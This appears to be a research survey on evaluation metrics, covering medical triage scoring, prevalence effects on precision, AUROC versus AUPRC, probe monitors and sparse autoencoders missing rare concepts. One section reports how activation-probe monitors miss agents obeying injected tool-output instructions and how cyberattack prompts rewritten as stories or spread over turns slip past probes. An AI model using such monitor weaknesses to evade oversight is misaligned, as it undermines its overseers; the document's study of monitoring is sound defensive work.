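Hospitals often record details such as a patient's age or the scanner used, and it is common to break scores down by these. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes such subset scores as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the subtypes that matter may not match any recorded detail. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that clustering a network's activations may also fail to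 separate the cases it gets wrong, because training pushes the network to ignore differences that don't help it predict the label.

### MedTric's criticism of both averages

Even with complete labels, evaluators must decide how much each error should count. Saha, Garain and colleagues (2023) argue in *MedTric* that neither usual average suits diagnosis. The micro average favours systems that do well on common conditions, although rare diseases are often of most concern. The macro average fails when the common condition is the most serious one. For example, a heart monitor that detects nine rare, harmless irregularities perfectly but misses 40% of cases of a common, dangerous one would still have a macro recall of 96%.

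They also object that F1 can rate a system that misses diagnoses above one that only adds extra ones. For a condition with 100 true cases, a system that finds 80 and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 160/180, or 0.89. A system that finds all 100 but raises 30 false alarms has an F1 of 200/230, or 0.87, so it scores lower even though the first system missed 20 sick patients. Switching between micro and macro averaging can't fix this, because the problem is in the F1 formula itself.

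Saha and colleagues propose a score, MedTric, with a severity weight s_c for each condition. Each hit adds s_c/n_c and each miss subtracts the same amount, where n_c is the number of true cases. They then rescale the total so that a perfect system scores 1 and a system that never diagnoses anything scores 0. For a system with no false alarms, and without an optional penalty for contradictory diagnoses, the formula reduces to

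MedTric = Σ s_c · R_c / Σ s_c

This score is macro recall weighted by harm. False alarms lower the score, but by less when the extra diagnosis resembles a condition the patient has.

Because the score divides by n_c, it doesn't change with the mix of patients. In one of the paper's examples, a system always detects conditions A and B and detects condition X half the time. When X is present in 100 of 1,000 patients, the system's per-example F1 is 0.983. When X is present in 900, it is 0.850. MedTric is 0.833 both times, the mean of 100%, 100% and 50%. This consistency makes it easier to compare systems tested in different hospitals. To estimate how many patients a system will miss, a hospital still needs to know how common each condition is there.

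There is little evidence that MedTric is better than other metrics. Saha and colleagues generated random predictions for three medical datasets and checked whether each metric scored wrong diagnoses below missed ones and missed ones below extra ones. Only MedTric did so every time, but they had designed it to produce that order. They didn't test whether systems with higher scores lead to better care. Their proof that a miss is always penalized more than a false alarm holds only if the severity weights are equal or nearly equal. With very unequal weights, a false alarm for a grave condition can lower the score more than missing a minor one.

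The severity weights are still the most useful part of the proposal. The metric's formula removes the effect of frequency, and someone with medical knowledge sets the severity weights.

### Counting under-triage separately

Emergency departments sort patients by urgency, which is called triage. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, which can delay urgent treatment. Over-triage is the opposite error and mainly uses up staff and beds. Several studies from 2026 report under-triage separately.

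In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict five levels of urgency from vital signs and a short description of the patient's complaint. They used two collections of emergency visits. The larger, MIMIC-IV-ED, has 418,100 visits. The training penalty for each error is the number of levels by which the model is wrong, multiplied by a weight that can differ for under- and over-triage. If the ratio of the under-triage weight to the over-triage weight is 3, rating a patient two levels too low is penalized three times as heavily as rating one two levels too high. The researchers tried four ratios and got the following results on MIMIC-IV-ED.

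| Penalty ratio (under : over) | Macro F1 | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 0.744 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 0.743 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 (their choice) | 0.742 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 0.734 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Equal penalties gave the highest macro F1 but also the most under-triage, so a researcher who chose the setting by macro F1 would have chosen the one that under-rated the most patients. Compared with the ratio of 3, equal penalties raised under-triage by more than a third and macro F1 by only 0.002, a gain that could be chance because macro F1 varied by 0.006 between training runs. The pattern was the same in the second collection, MC-MED, where equal penalties raised macro F1 from 0.718 to 0.721 and under-triage from 11.2% to 14.7%.

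Macro F1 misses the difference because it treats the five levels as unordered categories. Assigning a level-2 patient to level 1 or level 3 adds one false negative for level 2 and one false positive for the assigned level. The formula gives no extra weight to the level-3 error, which is more dangerous. Under-triage rates help a hospital see the tradeoff, but they don't determine which ratio is best. A ratio of 5, for example, lowers under-triage further but raises over-triage to 18.5%.

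*Multimodal Attention-based Deep Learning for Emergency Triage with Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a model that improved the average score but not under-triage of the most urgent patients. The study sorts patients into red, yellow and green zones, with red the most urgent. The new model raised macro-average F1 from 68.39 to 70.09. Over ten experiments, however, it under-rated 385 red-zone patients, compared with 380 for the older model, although it sent fewer of them to green (66 instead of 74). The larger change was in the yellow zone, where the number of patients wrongly rated green fell from 1,375 to 1,157. A macro average can therefore rise because of the middle class while total under-triage in the most urgent class barely changes.

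Other triage studies build the difference between the two errors into the score. *Dental-TriageBench* (2026) reports macro recall next to macro F1, on the grounds that a missed referral can delay care and a modest number of extra referrals is often less harmful. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026), on spotting patients who may have HIV, uses F2, a version of F1 that counts each miss four times as heavily as a false alarm:

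F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

In the earlier example with 100 true cases, the system that missed 20 patients has an F2 of 0.83 and the one with 30 false alarms has an F2 of 0.94, which reverses their F1 ranking.

### What carries over to interpretability

Hidden subtypes are as much of a problem for interpretability as for medicine. A probe for self-harm could find nearly all the messages that state it outright but few of those that only hint at it, and a single label for both would hide the difference. Researchers can borrow the medical remedies, starting with separate labels for known subtypes. Clustering by activations is convenient because researchers already have them, but it would miss any distinction that the model doesn't represent.

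The direction of errors also matters. An intervention on a model that sorts health messages can make it label emergencies as routine or routine cases as emergencies, and a single accuracy figure counts both errors equally.

Medicine's standard list of labels is harder to copy in interpretability research. The ICD exists independently of any one research team, so a reader can tell that a paper with results for 50 codes has left out thousands. Interpretability researchers often make up their own list of concepts, or take it from a language model's descriptions of an SAE's latents, so readers can't tell what is missing. The macro average then depends heavily on which concepts are on the list. If a method scores 60% on ten concepts and the evaluator adds ten easy ones on which it scores 95%, the macro average rises to 77.5% even though the method hasn't changed. The length of the list has a large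 effect in medical coding too. When Motzfeldt and colleagues had a mid-sized version of their system choose from all 70,000 codes instead of about 1,000, its micro F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32 and its macro F1 from 0.24 to 0.14.

Medical labels have errors too. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) found signs that coders had left out some frequent MIMIC-III codes in up to 35% of the cases where they belonged. But researchers could discover this by checking the notes, because doctors broadly agree on what a diagnosis means. The name of an SAE latent often comes from the same kind of text that researchers then use to test the name, which makes a wrong name harder to catch.

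Hospitals can also count how often each diagnosis occurs among their patients. In interpretability, the evaluator usually decides how common a concept is in the test set, and may not know how often it comes up when the model is in use. Triage also has an agreed scale of urgency, so researchers can at least tell which errors are dangerous. No such scale exists for the concepts inside a language model, so anyone who wants to weight errors by harm has to choose the weights and defend them.

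## Why can a strong detector fail when its concept is rare?

A detector that does well on a test set can produce mostly false alarms in use, because texts without the concept may vastly outnumber texts with it. Suppose a probe for self-harm flags 95% of the messages that mention self-harm (its recall) and 1% of the messages that don't (its false-positive rate). If one message in 1,000 mentions self-harm, more than 90% of the probe's alarms are false.

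### From recall to precision

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. The probe correctly flags a share πR of all messages and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)F. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to a million messages, with R at 95% and F at 1% throughout.

| Prevalence | True cases | Found | False alarms | Precision |
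|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.5 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

The same relationship is easier to work with as odds:

true alarms / false alarms = (R / F) × π / (1 − π)

Here R/F is 95, so a positive result from the probe multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 95. In a balanced test set, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 95 to 1. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, they start at 1 to 999 and end at about 1 to 10.5.

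For a rare concept, lowering the false-positive rate therefore improves precision much more than raising recall does. If the concept occurs once in 1,000 cases, raising recall from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate increases it to 16%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, or to about 0.001% if the concept occurs once in 100,000 cases.

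Whether a precision of 8.7% counts as failure depends on what happens to the flagged messages. A health service might be willing to have staff read 10,940 flagged messages to find 950 patients at risk. It would be much less willing to block all of them automatically, because 9,990 are harmless.

### AUROC, the precision-recall area and the Matthews correlation

Most detectors give each text a score and flag those above a cut-off. Moving the cut-off traces out two curves. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and AUROC is the area under it. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is usually abbreviated to AUPRC. Both areas are averages over cut-offs. If t takes the score of each true case in turn, then

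AUROC = 1 − mean of F(t)

AUPRC = mean of precision(t)

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the second formula as 1 − (1 − π) · mean of F(t)/q(t), where q(t) is the share of all texts that score above t. Prevalence affects AUPRC through π and q but doesn't affect AUROC. A detector that scores texts at random has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but its AUPRC equals the prevalence.

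Suppose detector A ranks 1% of the harmless messages above every true case and the other 99% below. Its AUROC is 0.99 at any prevalence. With 100 true cases and 100 harmless messages, one harmless message ranks above the true cases, and AUPRC is 0.96. With 100 true cases and 99,900 harmless messages, 999 harmless messages rank above them, and AUPRC is 0.05. So a high AUROC, such as the 98.2% that Basu and colleagues report for a probe on their patient cases, doesn't determine a detector's precision in use.

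In practice, AUROC can still change slightly with prevalence. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* found that it stayed mostly flat across prevalences for six models, with minor fluctuations when prevalence was extremely low. A test set with very few true cases would produce fluctuations like these by chance.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) applies to one cut-off. It is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's answers, and it runs from −1 to 1:

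MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

In terms of rates, with q as the share of texts flagged, this equals

MCC = (R − F) · √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, want MCC to become the standard score for yes-or-no classification. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, favours MCC for imbalanced data and warns that precision, accuracy and F1 depend on prevalence. MCC depends on prevalence too. For the self-harm probe, it falls from 0.94 in the top row of the table to 0.68, 0.29 and 0.03 in the rows below. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, consider this a drawback because MCC may underestimate a classifier when prevalence is high or extremely low. Setting π to one half in the formula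 would remove the dependence, but the probe would then score 0.94 in every row, which would hide the growing share of false alarms.

Wrong labels add to the problem, and their effect can be severe when a concept is rare. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) names imperfect reference labels and prevalence as common reasons why measured accuracy differs from true accuracy. Suppose one message in 1,000 mentions self-harm, and the people labelling the test set wrongly mark one harmless message in 1,000 as self-harm. About half the messages labelled as self-harm are then mistakes, so a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of about 50%.

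### The dispute over the two areas

Biomedical researchers have argued for years about whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve when true cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued for precision-recall curves in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. In one of their simulations, a detector found 500 of 1,000 true cases at one cut-off. It raised 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000, so precision fell from 76% to 24%, but the point on the ROC curve did not move. They also simulated two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.8, only one of which ranked many true cases at the very top, and the precision-recall curves showed the difference between them.

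They then re-tested published software for finding microRNA genes, short genes that help regulate others. One test set contained 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates from a worm's genome. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, and an AUROC of 0.772. On another test set, MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.992 and an AUPRC of 0.945. Prevalence can't explain the difference in AUROC. A likelier reason is that the negatives in the second set were shuffled gene sequences, which are probably easier to reject than the real stretches of RNA used in the first.

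Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that a score that changes with the test set is a poor measure of the detector itself. In their simulations, the same point on the same ROC curve gave a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC, or dividing AUPRC by it, did not make results from different prevalences comparable. For readers who care about the top of the ranking, they suggest measuring the ROC area only up to a false-positive rate of 10%. This partial area separated two detectors similar to the pair in Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation. The limit would have to be much lower for a very rare concept, because at one case in 1,000, a false-positive rate of 10% means 99,900 false alarms per million messages.

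McDermott and colleagues object to AUPRC for a different reason. When a harmless text ranks directly above a true case, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it usually raises AUPRC more near the top. If the first true case moves from second place to first, precision at its rank rises from 50% to 100%. If the 50th true case moves from place 1,001 to place 1,000, precision at its rank rises by about 0.005 percentage points.

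Their theorem isn't quite right that the higher swap always raises AUPRC more. It usually does, because precision tends to be lower further down a ranking. But suppose a ranking has nine harmless texts, then eleven true cases, then one harmless text and one true case. Moving the first true case up one place raises its precision from 10% to 11.1%, while moving the last one up raises its precision more, from 54.5% to 57.1%.

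This pattern can put groups with few cases at a disadvantage. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made whichever change to the ranking most improved the overall score. Both groups improved when that score was AUROC, but with AUPRC the higher-prevalence group gained most, and in the more realistic simulation detection got worse in the other group. The evidence from real data is weaker. Across four datasets, each split by sex and by race, results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias towards the higher-prevalence group grew with the difference in prevalence. Their proof also assumes that scores for the low-prevalence group are perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of texts with a score of 0.3 are true cases.

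The same bias could arise if researchers chose a self-harm probe by its AUPRC on pooled messages from two clinics, one of which receives many more messages about self-harm. Calculating AUPRC separately for each clinic would avoid it.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses are a serious problem, as in cancer screening, and AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and fairness between groups isn't a concern. That advice is hard to apply to a concept that is rare and dangerous. Detector A ranks 999 harmless messages above all 100 true cases, while a second detector, B, ranks 99 true cases first and the last one at the bottom. Both have an AUROC of 0.99, but AUPRC is 0.05 for A and 0.99 for B. If staff can read 200 messages, A finds none of the true cases and B finds 99. If they can read 1,100, A finds all 100 and B misses one. AUROC can't distinguish the two detectors, and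 AUPRC is higher for B even when staff can read enough messages for A to find more true cases.

Choosing between A and B requires knowing how many false alarms the staff can handle, which neither area measures. Comparing their recall at that number of false alarms answers the question directly. The dispute continues, however. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) still describes precision-recall evaluation as often more informative for rare conditions. McDermott and colleagues had already found a stronger form of this claim in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it.

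### AxBench's detection test

Interpretability benchmarks often use balanced test sets, which make precision look high. AxBench, from Wu and colleagues, has about 72 test texts per concept, half of which contain the concept. A language model writes the positive texts by answering instructions and working the concept into its answers. The ordinary negatives are answers to unrelated instructions. The test also includes hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept but with a different meaning. For the concept "river banks", a hard negative could mention a savings bank.

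Hard negatives make the test more demanding, but the benchmark has only about 36 negatives per concept, so a single false alarm produces a false-positive rate of nearly 3%. It therefore can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.01% on any one concept, although that difference would determine whether a detector for a rare concept is usable.

Wu and colleagues therefore also ran the version described earlier, with a prevalence of about 1%. These are the mean results for one layer of the model Gemma-2-2B.

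| Method | AUROC | F1, balanced | F1, about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.934 | 0.739 |
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.918 | 0.711 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.908 | 0.675 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.529 |
| Prompted language model | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.444 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.742 | 0.778 | 0.183 |
| SAE | 0.735 | 0.765 | 0.281 |

The order of the methods barely changes, as Wu and colleagues note, but the gaps between them change a great deal. The linear probe leads the SAE by 0.14 on balanced F1 and by 0.39 at 1%. Linear artificial tomography, which looks for a direction in the differences between pairs of activations, is slightly ahead of the SAE on AUROC and balanced F1 but well behind it at 1%.

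A balanced test set also allows a high F1 without any ability to detect the concept. A detector that flags every text has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 0.67, so the SAE's 0.765 is only about 0.1 higher. At a prevalence of 1%, the same detector's F1 is 0.02.

Many safety-relevant concepts are much rarer than one in 100. If the probe's F1 of 0.675 at 1% came from equal precision and recall, its false-positive rate would be about 0.33%. At the same cut-off, its precision would fall to 17% for a concept found in one in 1,000 examples and 0.2% for one found in one in 100,000. These figures may be optimistic, since Wu and colleagues chose the cut-offs that maximised F1.

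### Probes at a fixed false-positive rate

A monitor needs a cut-off before it goes into use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) set cut-offs on separate calibration data to keep false alarms below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then measured recall on test data. The monitors in the table combine a model's activations with features of the visible text. The third monitor checks an AI agent for signs that it will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output.

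| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall at 5% limit (actual false alarms) | Recall at 10% limit (actual false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| The agent will obey the hidden instruction | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20%) |

The high-stakes monitor has an AUROC of 0.957 but misses about a third of the cases at the 5% limit. This is partly because its cut-off is cautious, with only 0.7% of harmless inputs setting off an alarm. Even that false-positive rate is too high for a rare concept. If one in 1,000 inputs were high-stakes, precision would be about 9% at the monitor's recall of 64%.

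The agent results are worse. A monitor that used the average activation over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, yet at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the hidden instruction at least once. For the combined monitor, a cut-off meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 20%, because the test cases differed from the calibration cases. (Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance, so the result carries less weight than planned.)

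Gao found that probes can still help. On high-stakes inputs, adding activations to the text features raised recall at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor for the low-false-alarm part of the ROC curve. This raised recall at the 10% limit from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms, but lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, so a researcher who selected monitors by AUROC would have rejected the change. A similar attempt at the 5% limit cut recall from 72% to 57%.

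Setting a strict cut-off takes many harmless examples. If a researcher places it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most α requires

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

Calibration requires 59 independent harmless cases for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In Gao's fourth dataset, on an agent that uses a web browser, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but the dataset had only 23 such cases. No cut-off met either limit tested, so the monitor never raised an alarm.

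False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the checks are independent, a harmless task with n checks sets off at least one alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a false-positive rate of 5% per check, this probability is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty.

Long prompts raise a related problem, because each token is another chance for a false alarm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested probes for cyberattack requests on prompts that were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks, because the few relevant tokens hardly changed the average. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The probe the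 researchers selected for further tests uses the highest average over short stretches of text. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

Its results on other prompts show how much error rates depend on the kind of text. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job.

| Test prompts | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
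|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted average of all tests | Both | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The weighted average counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, because attacks are rare and the researchers want almost no ordinary users to set off an alarm. That is sensible, but it means a probe can have an average error of 2.6% while missing 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

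Even with so few false alarms on ordinary traffic, most alarms could be false. If one prompt in 10,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary short prompts, only about 1.3% of the selected probe's alarms would be correct. To address this, the researchers pass uncertain cases to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

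In a simpler version of this remedy, a second detector checks every message that the first one flags. If the second detector also has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first one's, then precision rises from 8.7% to 90% when the concept appears in one in 1,000 messages, and recall falls to 90%. But the second detector is more likely to flag a harmless message if the first one did. If it wrongly confirmed 14% of the false alarms, the rate at which Flash flagged harmless cybersecurity questions, precision would reach only 39%.

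## Why do sparse autoencoders miss rare concepts, and do their scores show it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a fixed number of latents, and training puts them where they lower the average error most. A concept that rarely appears in the training data adds little to that average, so an SAE can leave it out with almost no increase in average error. Most SAE scores are also averages, so they hardly change when a rare concept is missing.

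### How training divides up the latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe SAE training as a problem of allocation. Suppose an SAE has N latents and gives n_i of them to concept i, which is present in a share p_i of the training data. If L_i(n_i) is the average loss on concept i when it is present, the expected loss is

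Σ p_i · L_i(n_i), where Σ n_i = N

The loss for each concept includes both the reconstruction error and the penalty for active latents. These losses add up across concepts if each latent responds to only one concept and different concepts use perpendicular directions. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs break both assumptions to some extent.

In the simplest case, a concept is either fully present or absent. When it is present but has no latent, the loss is 1. One latent can reconstruct it perfectly, leaving only the penalty λ for an active latent, and further latents don't help. If concept i appears with frequency p_i, its first latent therefore lowers the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ). This reduction is proportional to p_i, so the loss is lowest when the N most common concepts get one latent each and the rest get none, where N is the number of latents.

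In an invented example, λ is 0.1 and an SAE trained on health messages has only two latents for three concepts.

| Concept | Share of training texts | Saving from its first latent |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 1 in 10 | 0.09 |
| Refills | 1 in 100 | 0.009 |
| Self-harm | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 |

The two latents represent appointments and refills. Leaving out self-harm adds 0.00009 to the loss, less than 0.1% of the 0.1101 loss with no latents. The formula has no term for how serious a concept is.

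More latents would help, but the overall loss is a poor indicator of what is still missing. Michaud and colleagues assume that a concept's frequency falls with its rank i as a power law, p_i ∝ i^−(1+α). The total loss then falls smoothly as the number of latents N grows, in proportion to N^−α. An SAE can follow this curve exactly and still miss every concept beyond the N most common.

### Common concepts with many shades

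Some concepts vary in ways that a single latent can't capture. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the simplest example, points around a circle. Each latent covered an arc, and adding latents shortened the arcs, which lowered the loss slightly. Dozens of latents could share the circle before the loss levelled off. A common concept that varies like this could take latents that would otherwise go to rarer concepts.

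Suppose appointments vary in this way (by time, clinic and so on), and their loss with n latents is n^−0.5. Going from 20 latents to 21 then saves 0.00054, six times what the first self-harm latent would save. Under the best allocation, appointments get almost 70 latents before self-harm gets one.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly extra latents stop reducing the loss on a concept. If the loss on each concept falls as n^−β and β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so a wider dictionary uses a growing share of its latents on concepts it has already found. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues gave only the most common concept this kind of variation, and an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million concepts.

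They leave open whether this happens in real SAEs. Their best argument against it comes from another artificial test, in which a concept varied in strength as well as in position on the circle or sphere. The loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction and one for its opposite. In SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, they also found few latents that pointed in nearly the same direction as another. Many would do so if the SAEs were using them to divide a common concept into fine slices.

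The estimate of α that suggests otherwise looks mistaken. Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly latent frequency falls with rank in two Gemma SAEs, found exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and took α to be roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is 1 + α, so these measurements would make α negative, and common concepts wouldn't crowd out rare ones in this way. The frequencies of latents may also differ from those of concepts. Even if α is negative, an SAE with too few latents still leaves out the rarest concepts.

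### Tests with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 features, the most common appearing in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents each, enough for one latent per feature.

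All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The first three could still explain so much variance partly because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences.

The allocation model can't fully explain these failures, because it predicts that 3,200 latents would cover all 3,200 features. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none but explained about 67% of the variance. So those three fail for a reason unrelated to rarity, while TopK misses features mainly when some are much rarer than others.

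TopK autoencoders may miss rare concepts because they learn them slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that ordinary gradient descent learns rarely active features more slowly. If learning speed is proportional to frequency, a feature present in 1 in 100,000 samples takes 1,000 times as long to learn as one present in 1 in 100. Training can end before the rare feature has a usable latent, even if the dictionary has room for it.

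### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence from a real language model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. To check whether an SAE had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming the concept and took the five most active latents. Sonnet wrote a description of each, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

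Sonnet could list every London borough when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Templeton and colleagues then compared coverage with frequency for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones seldom did. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 12 million of the 34 million latents were live, so the threshold was slightly below one in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents.

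This fits the allocation model if frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the Nth most common item is about N times rarer than the most common one. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law as a speculative explanation. Their measurements are also rough, because they counted mentions by searching for each name in text similar to the training data, so the count for the element lead includes uses of the verb. And because the SAE's training data closely resembled Sonnet's, they couldn't tell whether a concept lacked a latent because it was rare in the SAE's data or in Sonnet's.

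The count of live latents can also miss latents that represent rare concepts. If a latent were active on one token in 50 million, a sample of 10 million tokens would have about an 80% chance of never activating it, in which case it would count as dead. Some of the 22 million "dead" latents may therefore have represented very rare concepts, although most were probably useless.

An SAE may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state could together identify New York City. A classifier trained on many latents might then detect the concept well. But someone who searched the latents' descriptions for New York City would find nothing, and couldn't strengthen or weaken the concept by changing a single latent.

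Larger SAEs used some of their extra latents for finer distinctions and some for new concepts. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. The largest SAE contained latents related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, so a safety-relevant concept won't necessarily be missing.

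### Variance explained

Researchers commonly report how much of the variance in the activations an SAE explains:

variance explained = 1 − mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ the SAE's reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. Variance explained is an average over tokens that gives large variations the most weight. Suppose a concept appears in one token in 100,000 and accounts for 5% of the variation in those tokens' activations. An SAE that misses the concept completely loses only 0.00005 percentage points of variance explained.

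A single strong direction can distort the score much more. In many language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest, and most of the variance lies along one direction, the largest component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the unexplained share U into two parts. If w is the share of the variance in the largest component, then

U_total = w · U_largest + (1 − w) · U_rest

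SAEs reconstruct the largest component almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error lies outside it. The unexplained share of the remaining variance, U_rest, is therefore about U_total / (1 − w), where U_total is the unexplained share of the total variance and w is the largest component's share of the total variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.9%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the largest component, an unexplained share about 890 times higher than the one reported for the total.

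All concepts outside that direction get very little weight, whether rare or common. The distortion varies widely between models. In Gemma Scope 2, a set of published SAEs, the error outside the largest component was only about twice the reported error. Delisle and Tan suggest removing the largest component before training and adding it back afterwards. This cut the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. The corrected score still gives rare concepts little weight because it is still an average over tokens.

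Choosing the SAE that explains the most variance can mean choosing one that matches the true features less well. *SynthSAEBench* found that Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained to reconstruct activations from smaller subsets of their latents, matched known features best but explained variance poorly.

Scores based on the latents can also hide the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an artificial "perfect" SAE with 4,096 latents that exactly match the first 4,096 of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features. This SAE scores 1.0 on both F1 and the match between latent and feature directions. Both averages leave out the other 12,288 features, three quarters of the total, because no latent matches them.

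Korznikov and colleagues found that several common scores are nearly the same for a trained SAE and a partly random one. They kept each latent's output direction close to its random starting point throughout training. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. For detecting concepts with a few latents, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. SAEs with such similar average scores could still differ greatly on individual concepts.

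### Sensitivity in wider dictionaries

A latent can have a clear name and still miss many cases of what it names, because the name comes only from texts that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a latent responds to new texts similar to those that activate it, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*.

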